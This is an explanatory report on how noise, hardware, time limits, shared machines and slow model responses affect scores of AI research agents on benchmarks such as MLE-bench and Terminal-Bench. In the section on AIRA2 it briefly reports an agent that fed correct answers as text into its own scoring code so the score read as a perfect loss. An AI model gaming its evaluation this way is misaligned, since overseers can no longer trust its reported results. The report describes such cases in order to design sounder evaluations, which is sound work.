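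*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) comes closer to a training task. It used two conventional search algorithms to find reward functions for reinforcement learning, and scored each candidate on three seeds per task. One algorithm, CMA-ES, led random search by 0.707 to 0.610. On ten fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored 0.096 to 0.179 lower, and the best random-search finalist led by 0.632 to 0.596. Selecting candidates with lucky scores would explain these drops, but not why all the random-search finalists improved. The paper suggests that the new set of seeds may have differed from the old one, and that the assignment of CPUs added noise.

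### Fixed splits and hidden labels in AIRA2

Earlier work on MLE-bench found that agents' test results could get worse when they searched for longer. It attributed this to overfitting, in which the agent tunes its code to the validation examples until the code no longer does as well on others. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), whose paper *AIRA2* describes a research agent from Meta, suspected that the validation scores were unreliable to begin with.

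In the earlier systems, the agent calculated and reported its own score and could split the data differently for each candidate, so an inferior candidate could win because its split was easy. The system could also misread a score from a program's output, or the agent's scoring code could contain a bug. In one contest, an agent supplied the correct answers as text where the scoring function expected numbers, and the function returned a perfect loss of 0.0 for any predictions. A search that relies on such a score will keep treating that program as its best one indefinitely.

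AIRA2 takes the scoring away from the agent. Before the search starts, it randomly splits the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final submission from among them afterwards. All candidates and all repeats of a run use the same split, and the agent never sees the labels of the two smaller parts. When the agent submits a candidate, the system scores it in a separate container and returns only the score.

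Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the agent with and without this protocol on 30 MLE-bench competitions, normally with three runs of each. They measured percentile rank, the percentage of other entries on the human leaderboard that a submission beats:

| | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

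The standard errors are about 4 points. Calculated from the table, the gains are 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, but the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4 without explaining the difference. By either count, the agent without the protocol gained nothing from two more days of search.

The paper concludes that the reported overfitting came from evaluation noise. If the agent had been overfitting to the search data, choosing the submission by its search score should have led to worse test results as the search went on. Instead, the results kept improving and were almost as good as when the submission was chosen by its score on the separate 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that real overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

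This is good evidence against overfitting in AIRA2 itself, but the ablation (a test that removes part of a system) doesn't show which kind of noise caused the damage, because it removed the fixed split, the hidden labels, the outside scoring and the separate selection data all at once. The separate data seems to have contributed little, but how much each of the other three contributed is unknown. "Noise" is also a loose term for some of the problems, since a scoring bug gives the same wrong answer every time.

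The protocol removes differences between splits and errors in scoring, but it does not change the randomness of training. The gain of 15 to 20 points therefore does not measure how much GPU nondeterminism hurts an agent's performance.

### Repeats, shared seeds and minimum gains

Against training noise, the obvious defence is to run the code again, but each repeat takes the place of a new idea. With 100 runs, an agent can try 100 ideas once or 25 ideas four times. Four runs halve the noise of an average, so at *s* = 0.0007 the false gain from useless changes falls from 0.0018 to 0.0007. Whether the agent also finds better code depends on how much the ideas really differ. Under the same assumptions as before, the winner's expected real advantage over the average idea, in bits per byte, is:

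| Standard deviation of the real effects | 100 ideas, one run each | 25 ideas, four runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00035 (half the noise) | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0007 (equal to the noise) | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0014 (twice the noise) | 0.0031 | 0.0027 |

Repeating every experiment is worthwhile only when the real differences between ideas are smaller than the noise, though it always makes the reported score more accurate. Repeating only the best ideas takes fewer runs. An agent could try 80 ideas once and then run the best five four more times each, for 100 runs in total. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) does roughly this. It first measures the seed noise, then judges each change on one seed and reruns the top few on a fresh seed, adding a second only if the first is inconclusive.

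The agents of Gao and colleagues combine repeats with a minimum gain. They immediately accept an improvement of more than two standard deviations. For a smaller one, they train again with another seed and keep the change only if both runs beat the champion. This filter is fairly weak. If the champion's score comes from a single ordinary run, a useless change beats it in both runs a third of the time, because each of the three scores is equally likely to be the worst. About 42% of useless changes would also trigger a second run, so 100 runs would cover only about 70 ideas.

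A stricter threshold needs no extra runs but rejects small improvements. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41 × 0.0007, or about 0.001, so a threshold of two standard deviations would be 0.002. Starting from their champion, Gao and colleagues' agents accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730. The average gain per change was 0.0007, far below that threshold, and one of the seven changes only recalibrated the champion against noise. Still, picking the luckiest of 93 runs would explain only about 0.0017 of the total gain of 0.0047, so much of the progress was probably real.

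Running the old and new code with the same seed takes no extra compute, and some of the random variation in their scores may cancel out in the comparison. The variance of the difference is 2*s*²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. If the runs stay similar, ρ may be high, but even a tiny change can make them diverge. With a single shared seed, the agent can also find changes that help only with that seed. Sharing the validation examples is more dependable, because changing the training code doesn't change them.

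In Hu and Tang's instruction-rewriting experiments, none of the acceptance rules they tested reliably beat simply keeping whichever version scored higher. On one task, a standard significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind that simple rule with two different models, because it rejected too many real improvements. It was more useful to score the first and last versions at the end on 64 questions that the search had never used. This check used a tenth of the evaluation budget and removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

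Evidence on how many agents take such precautions is patchy. Autoresearch's basic rule has no margin for noise, while Gao and colleagues and the space-autonomy project built their checks into the scaffold. Hu and Tang cite an audit of 41 papers on self-improving agents that found validity controls were commonly missing.

An agent may check for noise unprompted and still not act on the result. On the blog The New Guard, a user describes an overnight autoresearch session of 94 experiments on a laptop GPU. After about 60 experiments with almost no progress, the agent reran the same configuration with a different seed and concluded that differences within 0.005 bits per byte were noise, but it still kept a change that had gained 0.003. This is one person's account, and a range from a seed test isn't a standard deviation. But 0.005 is about seven times the standard deviation that Gao and colleagues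 measured on an H100, where the same five minutes train a larger model. A threshold set on one machine may therefore be far too low on another.

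## How hardware and time limits change the amount of work an agent can do

Repeats, new ideas and longer training runs all compete for the same hours. How many experiments fit into those hours depends on the length of one cycle, in which the language model decides what to try and writes the code, and the computer then trains and scores a model. For an agent that runs one experiment at a time,

experiments completed = time limit / (model response time + training time)

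If an agent has 24 hours and each experiment takes 6 minutes for the language model to respond and 54 minutes for training, the agent completes 24 experiments. A GPU three times as fast cuts training to 18 minutes and each experiment to 24 minutes, so the agent completes 60. The number of experiments rises only 2.5 times because the response still takes 6 minutes. Even if training took no time, the agent could complete at most 240.

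A faster GPU helps less when training is a small part of the cycle. On a small dataset, training might take 2 minutes while the language model's response still takes 6. The faster GPU then raises the number of cycles from 180 to 216, or only 20%. Delays on a busy machine or at the language model's provider also lengthen the cycle, as does work that the GPU doesn't do, such as reading files and resizing images.

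Extra GPUs have a different effect from faster ones. If each GPU has its own worker (a copy of the agent that makes its own calls to the language model), the workers run whole cycles in parallel, and eight GPUs complete 192 experiments in the day. One GPU eight times as fast would complete about 113, because every cycle would still include 6 minutes of waiting for the language model. But the fast GPU could finish in 12 hours a job that takes an ordinary one four days. The eight workers could not finish that job within the limit unless one of them wrote code to split it across the GPUs.

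AIRA2 has one worker per GPU, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues report about eight times the throughput with eight GPUs. They estimate that agents running one experiment at a time try roughly 1 to 20 candidate programs a day on tasks with heavy training.

The training time in the formula is partly the agent's own choice. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, describe an agent from Google Cloud whose search prefers programs that run quickly. It rescales each program's validation score so that the worst so far gets 0 and the best gets 1, then multiplies the result by

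(running time / time limit)^(−0.07)

The penalty for longer running times is mild. A program that runs for four hours needs a rescaled score about 10% higher than that of a one-hour program to rank equally. With the penalty, 19.5% of the programs that MARS tried improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% without it. The standard errors are 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. With a penalty about twice as strong, the search favoured trivial models that trained fast.

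An agent can also make its experiments too short. In a contest on molecular properties, AIRA2 added an extra prediction task to its program, and the score fell. The log showed that training had ended after 15 minutes, with the loss still falling, although each program may run for nine hours. AIRA2 then trained a larger model for much longer and reached a bronze medal, an improvement that another dozen 15-minute experiments might well have missed. Further changes brought it to gold.

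### GPU memory

The number of experiments an agent can run rises gradually with GPU speed, but each model needs a minimum amount of GPU memory to train. One common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which hold the weight itself, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages used to set the step size. An A10, with 24 GB, can therefore hold at most about 1.5 billion weights, before counting the data and intermediate results. The same calculation gives 2.5 billion for the 40 GB A100 that Chen and colleagues used and 8.8 billion for each of AIRA2's 141 GB H200s.

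A model with 2 billion weights needs 32 GB by this method. It does not fit on the A10, however long the time limit, or on a card with 28 GB. It trains normally on the 40 GB card. More memory than that makes little difference to this model, although it permits larger batches, which may speed up training.

Programmers can often get under the memory threshold by accepting a slower run. They can use smaller batches, or discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. They can also freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones, which saves memory and time but may limit how much the model can learn. On a small GPU, an agent that uses these methods loses some speed, while one that doesn't may switch to a smaller model after its program crashes. An agent with two 24 GB GPUs can use them like one 48 GB GPU only if its code divides the model between them.

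### MLE-bench's tests with GPT-4o

In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested whether their choice of hardware affected MLE-bench scores. They wondered whether an agent would adapt to its machine, for instance by training smaller models without a GPU. The agent was GPT-4o in AIDE, a scaffold that writes a program, runs it, and repeatedly prompts the language model to improve it. It earned medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with the standard single A10, and 10.2% with two A10s. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

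The standard errors are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 points, so the test could have missed a small effect. The data are compatible with a benefit of almost two points from the first GPU. Two points would be a large gain for an agent that starts below 9%, but hardware clearly doesn't explain why GPT-4o failed to win medals in the other 90% of attempts. It produced a valid submission only 54.9% of the time. Its medals came largely from the easiest contests, where it succeeded in about 19% of attempts, compared with 3% in the medium group. Several of those easy contests have only a few megabytes of data, which a CPU can handle without a GPU.

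More time seemed to help the agent, whose medal rate was 8.7% with 24 hours and 11.8% with 100. However, Chan and colleagues also raised the maximum number of candidate programs from 500 to 5,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. With a maximum of 500 programs in 24 hours, an agent reaches the maximum early if its cycle averages less than 2.9 minutes, and after that neither extra hours nor a faster GPU can help it. Hourly snapshots of the 100-hour run show that the agent earned many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added more slowly afterwards. The number sometimes fell because AIDE replaced a good program with one that only looked better.

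These results come from one 2024 language model in one scaffold. An agent that can use a GPU well may depend on it much more, so the results don't show that hardware is unimportant in MLE-bench.

### Later agents with more time and more GPUs

Chen and colleagues ran the clearest test of time alone, giving MARS 4 or 24 hours on one A100. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as its language model, MARS earned medals in 28.4% of attempts with 4 hours and 43.1% with 24. On MLE-bench's public leaderboard, PiEvolve, an agent from Fractal AI Research, has a rate of 52.0% with 12 hours and 61.3% with 24. Both PiEvolve entries use the same language models, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues list it as a one-GPU agent, so the time limit is probably the main difference. Most of the gain came from contests of medium difficulty, where the rate rose from 45.6% to 58.8%. Both totals count missing attempts as failures, so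 part of the gap could reflect a difference in how many attempts finished.

PiEvolve gained 9.3 percentage points from one doubling of the time limit, and MARS gained about 5.7 per doubling, while GPT-4o gained about 1.5. The relative gains were similar, at about 16% more medals per doubling for GPT-4o and 18% for each of the others. The newer agents start from a much higher medal rate, so a similar relative gain adds more points. A slow machine can therefore lower a strong agent's score by more points than a weak agent's.

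MARS+, a larger version of MARS, earned medals in 62.7% of attempts, against 56.0% for the standard version with the same language model, Gemini 3 Pro. The gap of 6.7 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Its cause is unclear because MARS+ had two H100s instead of one A100, had 48 virtual processors instead of 12, and ran two searches at once. The improvement could come from faster training, more memory, or a second search that does not repeat the mistakes of the first. Running both searches on the original machine would show how much of the improvement came from the hardware.

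The experiments on AIRA2 cover a wider range. Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the language model and the type of GPU the same and varied the number of workers, with these results in percentile rank on 30 MLE-bench contests:

| | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
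| Eight GPUs, no shared search | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Going from one GPU to eight added 15.0 points at 24 hours, with most of the gain coming from the first four GPUs. Going from four to eight added 3.0 points at three hours and nothing measurable at 24 or 72 hours. The standard errors of the individual scores are between 3 and 4 points, but much of that appears to reflect differences in difficulty between contests. Those differences largely cancel when the versions are compared, because they all attempted the same contests.

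Only the number of workers changes in this comparison, but each worker adds a GPU, 12 processor cores, 120 GB of main memory and a separate stream of calls to the language model. The table therefore can't show how an agent with one stream of calls would perform with eight GPUs.

The last row shows that the extra experiments are of limited use if the workers don't share their results. In that version, each worker starts from scratch after every submission, and the system picks the best program at the end. Its score improved quickly at first, then levelled off at about what the one-GPU agent reached after 72 hours. In the full system, the workers modify and combine the best programs that any of them has found so far.

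Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared one and eight GPUs at the same total of GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. At 24 GPU-hours, which is three hours on eight GPUs or 24 hours on one, the eight-GPU version scored 3.1 points higher. The gap grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. Both versions run roughly the same number of experiments, so the difference comes from how they search. The researchers think eight workers explore a more varied set of programs, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one mediocre idea. The last two comparisons require one-GPU runs of 96 and 144 hours, but the paper gives the length of its runs as 72 hours.

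They then fitted a formula to the percentile rank *P* for *N* workers after *t* hours:

*P* = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 × log(2.631*t* + 1) × log(4.854*N* + 1)

The formula reproduces the scores in the table only with base-10 logarithms. For 24 hours, it predicts 57.4 with one worker (measured: 56.8) and 73.8 with eight (measured: 71.8). For a fixed total of GPU-hours, the product of the two logarithms is largest when the terms inside them are equal, so the best number of workers grows with the square root of the total. At 24 GPU-hours, the best choice is four workers for six hours, with a predicted score of 61.0, compared with 59.6 for eight workers and 57.4 for one.

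The formula describes AIRA2, not agents in general. By construction, its predicted score approaches 100 with enough hours or workers, but nobody has tested whether the real score does. The formula also depends on the language model. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues switched from Gemini 3.0 to 3.1, they kept the constant for the number of workers and refitted the other two. The refitted formula predicts a score of about 62 for eight workers after three hours, but the agent scored 71.7.

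### Five minutes per experiment

In most of these suites, the agent can decide how long each experiment runs. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) instead fixes training at five minutes per experiment, excluding start-up and compilation (preparing code for the GPU). Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and 100 overnight. The hourly figure includes only training time. If the language model's response and start-up together took one minute per experiment, the agent would run ten an hour.

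The fixed time limit makes very different programs comparable on one machine. An agent can double the size of the model or halve the batch size, then use the score to see which version learns more in five minutes. A larger model takes longer for each step, so it has to learn more per step to score better. If the programs were compared after an equal number of steps, the larger model would have an advantage that it would lose when training time is equal.

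The five-minute training limit makes scores from different machines incomparable, as Karpathy acknowledges. A faster GPU runs about the same number of experiments but does more training in each. Two people who run identical code on an H100 and a laptop get different losses, even if every calculation rounds in the same way. Their agents also search for different things, because each is looking for the best model its own machine can train in five minutes.

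The best size of model depends on the GPU because a larger model needs more arithmetic for every token it reads. In a fixed time it therefore sees less text. An invented rule shows how this plays out. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss is

1/√*N* + 4/√*D*

where *N* is the number of weights in millions and *D* the number of training tokens in millions. The first term falls as the model gets larger, and the second as it reads more text. Real models follow curves of this general shape with other numbers. Suppose also that a fast GPU can train 50 million weights on 800 million tokens in five minutes, or 25 million weights on twice as many, and that a slow GPU manages a quarter of that:

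| | 25 million weights | 50 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fast GPU | 0.300 | 0.283 |
| Slow GPU | 0.400 | 0.424 |

The larger model does better only on the fast GPU, so an agent that starts with 50 million weights and tries halving them would correctly keep the change on the slow GPU and reject it on the fast one. Under this rule, the best model size doubles each time the GPU becomes four times as fast.

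Karpathy suggests that people with small computers reduce the depth of the network from 8 layers to 4, use a smaller vocabulary and shorter passages of text, and lower the total batch size to around 16,000 tokens. He also warns that the default pattern of attention (the way each token draws on earlier ones) may run very inefficiently on other hardware. A design can therefore lose on a second machine because its code runs slowly there, even if it would learn just as much from each token.

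Some of the changes suggested for running autoresearch on a laptop make it a different task from the original. Training on simple children's stories instead of general text gives a much lower loss, which can't be compared with loss on general text. Scoring the model on less text also makes each result noisier.

The dependence on size also limits a shortcut that Karpathy recommends. Fortune quotes him as writing that agents can work on systems that need a lot of compute by using substitutes that need less, such as a smaller network. This saves a lot of time, but a change that improves a small model trained for five minutes may hurt a large model trained for much longer. An evaluator can check this by training both the original program and the final one at full size and comparing the results.

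### Choosing the unit of the budget

A budget in hours on the clock is only one way to make a comparison fair. The main alternatives each hold something different equal:

| Unit | What it holds equal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | The time people wait for a result | Faster or additional GPUs do more work in it |
| GPU-hours | Total time on GPUs | An hour on an old GPU counts as much as an hour on a new one |
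| Arithmetic operations | The amount of calculation in training | Efficient code earns no advantage, and memory limits remain |
| Number of experiments | The number of chances to learn from a result | One experiment may take a minute or nine hours |
| Money | The total bill, if it includes everything | Prices change, and many reports leave out the GPUs |

Comparing agents by GPU-hours instead of elapsed time can change which one comes first. With Gemini 3.1 and eight GPUs, AIRA2 reached a percentile rank of 81.5 after 24 hours, while CobraAgent, which uses one GPU, reached 72.7 in the same time. But AIRA2 used 192 GPU-hours and CobraAgent used 24. After three hours, when AIRA2 had also used 24 GPU-hours, its percentile rank was 71.7, about the same as CobraAgent's after 24 hours.

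GPU-hours are a fair measure of computation only when the runs being compared use the same type of GPU. An hour on one of AIRA2's H200s counts the same as an hour on MLE-bench's A10, although by Nvidia's specifications the H200 can perform roughly eight times as many 16-bit operations per second. GPU-hours do give a good idea of what a test costs to repeat. One attempt at each of MLE-bench's 75 contests takes 1,800 GPU-hours, while AIRA2's 72-hour runs on eight GPUs, with three attempts at each of 30 contests, take 51,840 GPU-hours.

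Setting a budget in arithmetic operations instead of time removes the effect of GPU speed. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight per training token, so an evaluator can calculate the total without timing the run. This budget is harder to apply to a Kaggle contest, where the agent may prefer decision trees to a neural network. It also fails to reward some of the skill that a research task is supposed to measure, because an agent that rewrites slow code to run twice as fast gets no extra training.

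When the budget is a fixed number of experiments, a slow language model or GPU doesn't reduce how many an agent can run. This works in autoresearch because each experiment trains for five minutes, so 100 experiments always contain 500 minutes of training. If there is no limit on the training in each experiment, the budget favours agents that train longest or have the fastest hardware.

GPU and language model use can be combined into a single dollar cost. Accounting for cost may change how agents compare, as results from Chen and colleagues show. With 24 hours each and Gemini 2.5 Pro, MARS earned medals in 43.1% of attempts and AIDE in 23.1%, but the language model cost $60.5 per contest for MARS and $10.6 for AIDE. With 4 hours, MARS earned medals in 28.4% of attempts at a cost of $9.6. Its lead over 24-hour AIDE was therefore about 5 points at roughly equal language model cost, compared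 with 20 points when both ran for 24 hours.

Those prices don't include the GPU. If an A100 costs an assumed $2 an hour, the totals are $17.6 for the short MARS run and $58.6 for AIDE, so the two no longer cost the same and the short MARS run looks even better. Language model prices also affect the comparison. MARS sends long prompts that contain the lessons from earlier experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more per token for prompts above 200,000 tokens. A change in these prices could change the comparison even if both agents stayed the same.

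No single measure of an agent's resources suits every question. Someone who wants to know what an agent could achieve by tomorrow needs wall-clock time on the hardware it would have, while someone comparing two search methods needs equal GPU-hours on the same GPU and similar spending on the language model. Readers can answer either question if the evaluator records wall-clock time, the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the cost of model calls.

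Reporting scores at several budgets is more informative than choosing one, and snapshots of a single long run can provide those scores without a separate run for each budget. But a snapshot's score can differ from that of a run with a shorter limit. AIRA2's three-hour scores come from 72-hour runs, whereas Chen and colleagues gave MARS a separate limit of four hours. An agent told it has three days may spend the first three hours on a model that takes ten hours to train, and its three-hour snapshot will then understate what it could have done with a three-hour deadline.

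## Shared machines, memory limits and slow model responses

An agent can get less done at one site than at another, even with the same GPU and time limit. It may share its machine with other jobs, the system may kill programs that use too much memory, and the language model may respond slowly. The most detailed measurements of these effects come from coding tasks, most of which involve no model training.

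### Anthropic's six resource settings

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a suite of 89 tasks in which an agent works at a command line, for instance to compile a program or set up a web server. Each task has a recommended processor count and amount of memory. When Anthropic ran the suite on its own cluster, its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to the way the cluster enforced the recommended values.

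A container has two memory settings: the guaranteed allocation, which the host machine reserves for it, and the kill limit, at which the system terminates it. The difference between the two is the container's headroom. Anthropic's cluster set both to the recommended value, which left no headroom, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's hosting provider let containers exceed that value temporarily.

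Short spikes in memory use are normal for coding agents. In the agents that *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured, the agent's own software used a steady 185 MB or so, while commands such as running tests or installing packages briefly raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB. Memory use changed by as much as 3 GB per second. Killing programs that exceed a limit based on average use would end many that need the extra memory only briefly.

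Anthropic then ran the suite under six settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, and the success rate rose overall:

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended values, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended values | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
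| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, and a difference at least this large would be very unlikely if the setting had no effect (p < 0.001). The small rise in success that accompanied it could easily have been chance. Most of the attempts that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution.

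The pattern changed above three times the recommended values, where errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to solutions that tight limits rule out, such as those that need large packages, resource-intensive extra processes or tests that use a lot of memory. Generous headroom therefore makes some tasks easier, as well as preventing accidental kills.

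Where the second effect begins is less certain than the overall rise. The gain up to three times the recommended values was about 2 points with a p-value of 0.40, which implies a standard error of more than 2 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 6 points. Anthropic reports no separate test for the gain above that setting.

Anthropic also varied the memory on SWE-bench, a suite of bugs and feature requests from real software projects, using 227 problems with 10 attempts each. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic expected memory to matter less here because these tasks need less of it. It gives no p-value for the gain, and with 2,270 attempts per setting, the margin of error could be about as large as the gain.

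### Limits that favour some models

One Terminal-Bench task, `bn-fit-modify`, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models first install the usual Python data science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Which approach succeeds therefore depends on the memory limit. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction in several Claude models but varied in size, and it did not test other companies' models rigorously.

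Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, tested 13 models from four companies on the same suite, five times with its memory and time limits and five times without them. They put the benefit of removing the limits at roughly 5 to 10 points, but their detailed results range more widely:

| Model | Success with limits | Success without limits | Gain in points |
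|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2-codex leads GPT-5.2 by 6 points with time and memory limits and trails it by 1 point without them. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The experiment lifted both limits together, so the gains may come more from the extra time than from the extra memory.

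Stated memory limits are not always enforced. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage computing workloads, gives agents a stated memory limit of 8 GB for their container. The container's records show the same limit, but the system did not enforce it, and measured memory use could exceed it. In such a setup, a careless agent can use more than 8 GB without being killed, and an agent that plans carefully around the limit leaves the extra memory unused.

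### What should carry over to training runs

Gupta and colleagues found that most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time under the limits. These included three machine learning tasks, so the limits matter for some machine learning work. `caffe-cifar-10` and `train-fasttext` involve training a model, and `torch-pipeline-parallelism` involves code that divides a network's training among several processes.

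Memory alone may explain little of this. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the suite's tasks and ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. More memory was the only change to `torch-pipeline-parallelism`, where the success rate rose from 8.3% to 10.0%, and to `gpt2-codegolf`, another task on Gupta and colleagues' list, where it rose from 15.0% to 18.3%. But the memory increases were modest. They were meant to leave some slack above what the reference solution needs, and an agent's own solution may need more. The success rate on `caffe-cifar-10` rose from 5.0% to 69.2%, but that repair also changed the instructions, the tests, the time limit and the number of processors.

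Accidental kills probably happen in research tasks too, and they may waste more time there. A kill six hours into training loses all six hours unless the program has been saving its progress, whereas a kill during a package installation loses only a few minutes. Training programs also have memory spikes, for instance when several data-loading processes each copy the dataset, or when the program collects all its predictions at the end. Agents on MLE-bench have already lost runs by overloading the machine's memory.

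The second effect should also carry over, because an agent with plenty of memory can load a whole dataset or combine the predictions of many models. Its size depends on how tight the limits are. Terminal-Bench sets limits for each task based on what the task's contributor used, whereas MLE-bench recommends 440 GB of memory for every contest, including those with only a few megabytes of data. Neither the factor of three nor the gain of 6 points is a good estimate for a suite like MLE-bench.

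A container can use spare main memory from its host, but a GPU's memory is fixed at, for example, 24 GB. When a program requests more GPU memory than is free, it normally stops with an error message that the agent can read and act on. By contrast, a kill for exceeding the container's main memory limit may end the whole attempt.

### Several tasks on one machine

Contention occurs when jobs that share hardware slow one another down or make one another fail. On a shared GPU, two equally demanding training jobs usually take turns and each run at about half speed. They also share its memory, so if one job holds 16 of 24 GB, a second that needs 10 GB will fail, although it would have run on an unused GPU. An agent that sees this error may unnecessarily switch to a smaller model.

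A training job can slow down even when it has a GPU to itself, if other jobs are using the CPU cores that read and prepare its data. Suppose a GPU can train on 1,000 images per second and a core needs 10 milliseconds to decode and resize one image. Twelve cores can prepare 1,200 images per second, which is enough to keep the GPU busy. If other jobs leave only four cores free, the GPU gets 400 images per second and is idle 60% of the time, and replacing it with a faster GPU would not speed up training.

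More processors can also cause problems, because many programs start one process for every core they detect, and inside a container they may detect all of the host's cores. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the AI company Z.ai had earlier repaired `caffe-cifar-10` by limiting the visible cores, because the parallel compilation kept running out of memory.

Shared disks affect jobs that read many small files, such as folders of images. The operating system normally keeps recently read files in spare main memory, so the second pass through a dataset is faster than the first. If another job on the machine takes that memory, the training job has to read the files from disk on every pass, which slows it down even if the other job doesn't use the disk or the GPU.

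Published MLE-bench setups differ in which resources tasks share. In *DataMaster*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 22 of the benchmark's contests to test an agent that improves training data. They ran it on a machine with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, with four tasks sharing each GPU. How much this slowed the agent depends on how often those tasks trained at the same time, which the paper doesn't report. If each task used its GPU half the time, independently of the others, at least one of the other three would be active during 88% of a task's training time. If each used it a fifth of the time, this would fall to 49%.

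ML-Master 2.0, another MLE-bench agent, had two RTX 4090 GPUs and 36 processors for each task, but each group of four tasks shared 1,008 GB of main memory and a 1 TB disk. That averages 252 GB of memory per task, below the recommended 440 GB, though one task can use more while the others need little. Separate GPUs keep tasks from slowing each other's GPU work, but one task can still fill the shared memory or disk. If the memory runs out, the system may kill a program from a task that didn't cause the shortage.

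Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave each AIRA2 worker its own GPU, processor cores and main memory to avoid contention, and they also scored candidate programs on a dedicated GPU. The drawback is that a worker's GPU sits idle while the worker waits for the language model. When four tasks share a GPU, another task can use that time.

If a site always puts four tasks on a GPU, the average slowdown is a site effect. The night-to-night variation in slowdown may not average out either, because repeats that run at the same time share it. If all three repeats of a task run on the same busy night, their scores will vary less than scores from three different nights would, and the standard error will be too small. The other tasks on the GPU are often runs of the same agent, so an agent that starts heavy training jobs slows itself down more than one that starts lighter jobs.

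### Waiting for the language model

In the earlier example with 54 minutes of training and a 6-minute response from the language model, doubling the response time means the agent runs about 9% fewer experiments. With the faster GPU, which cuts training to 18 minutes, the same delay means 20% fewer. A slow model provider therefore reduces the number of experiments by a larger percentage at a site with faster GPUs.

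In Du and colleagues' timings, one step of their agent took 31.6 minutes on average, including 24.0 minutes for commands and other tools. The remaining 7.6 minutes were presumably mostly language model responses. If those 7.6 minutes doubled, one stream of work would complete about 19% fewer steps in the same period.

Delays often come from rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens a customer may send per minute. After a refused request, the software usually waits and tries again, doubling the wait after each refusal. If the first wait is one second, the waits after eight refusals add up to more than four minutes. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), retries in this way. According to UK AISI's documentation, opening too many connections at once can slow an evaluation because agents end up waiting minutes for the next retry.

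An evaluator can delay model responses by running many tasks in parallel. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* describes rate limits, rather than local computing power, as the main constraint on parallel model calls. Gupta and colleagues saw this in their logs, where retries and uneven response times used up time that the agents needed for the task. Putting several tasks on one machine also divided its network bandwidth, which slowed the package downloads that nearly every task requires. An evaluator who adds machines without a higher rate limit may finish sooner but get lower scores.

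A delay lowers the score more when the agent is close to the time limit. In the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, more than half of all failed attempts ended at the limit. With GPT-5.4, the Codex scaffold scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, but the gap nearly closed when Buchanan and colleagues extended the limits to as much as 32 times their normal length. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's advantage therefore came from speed. The scaffolds caused these differences, but a delay from the model provider uses up the same time.

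Delays may affect scores less on research tasks than on Terminal-Bench, where only 11.8% of the attempts that ended at the time limit passed. An agent on a research task can still get a score if it has produced valid predictions or a trained model before time runs out. In that case, a delay only reduces the time it has to improve them.

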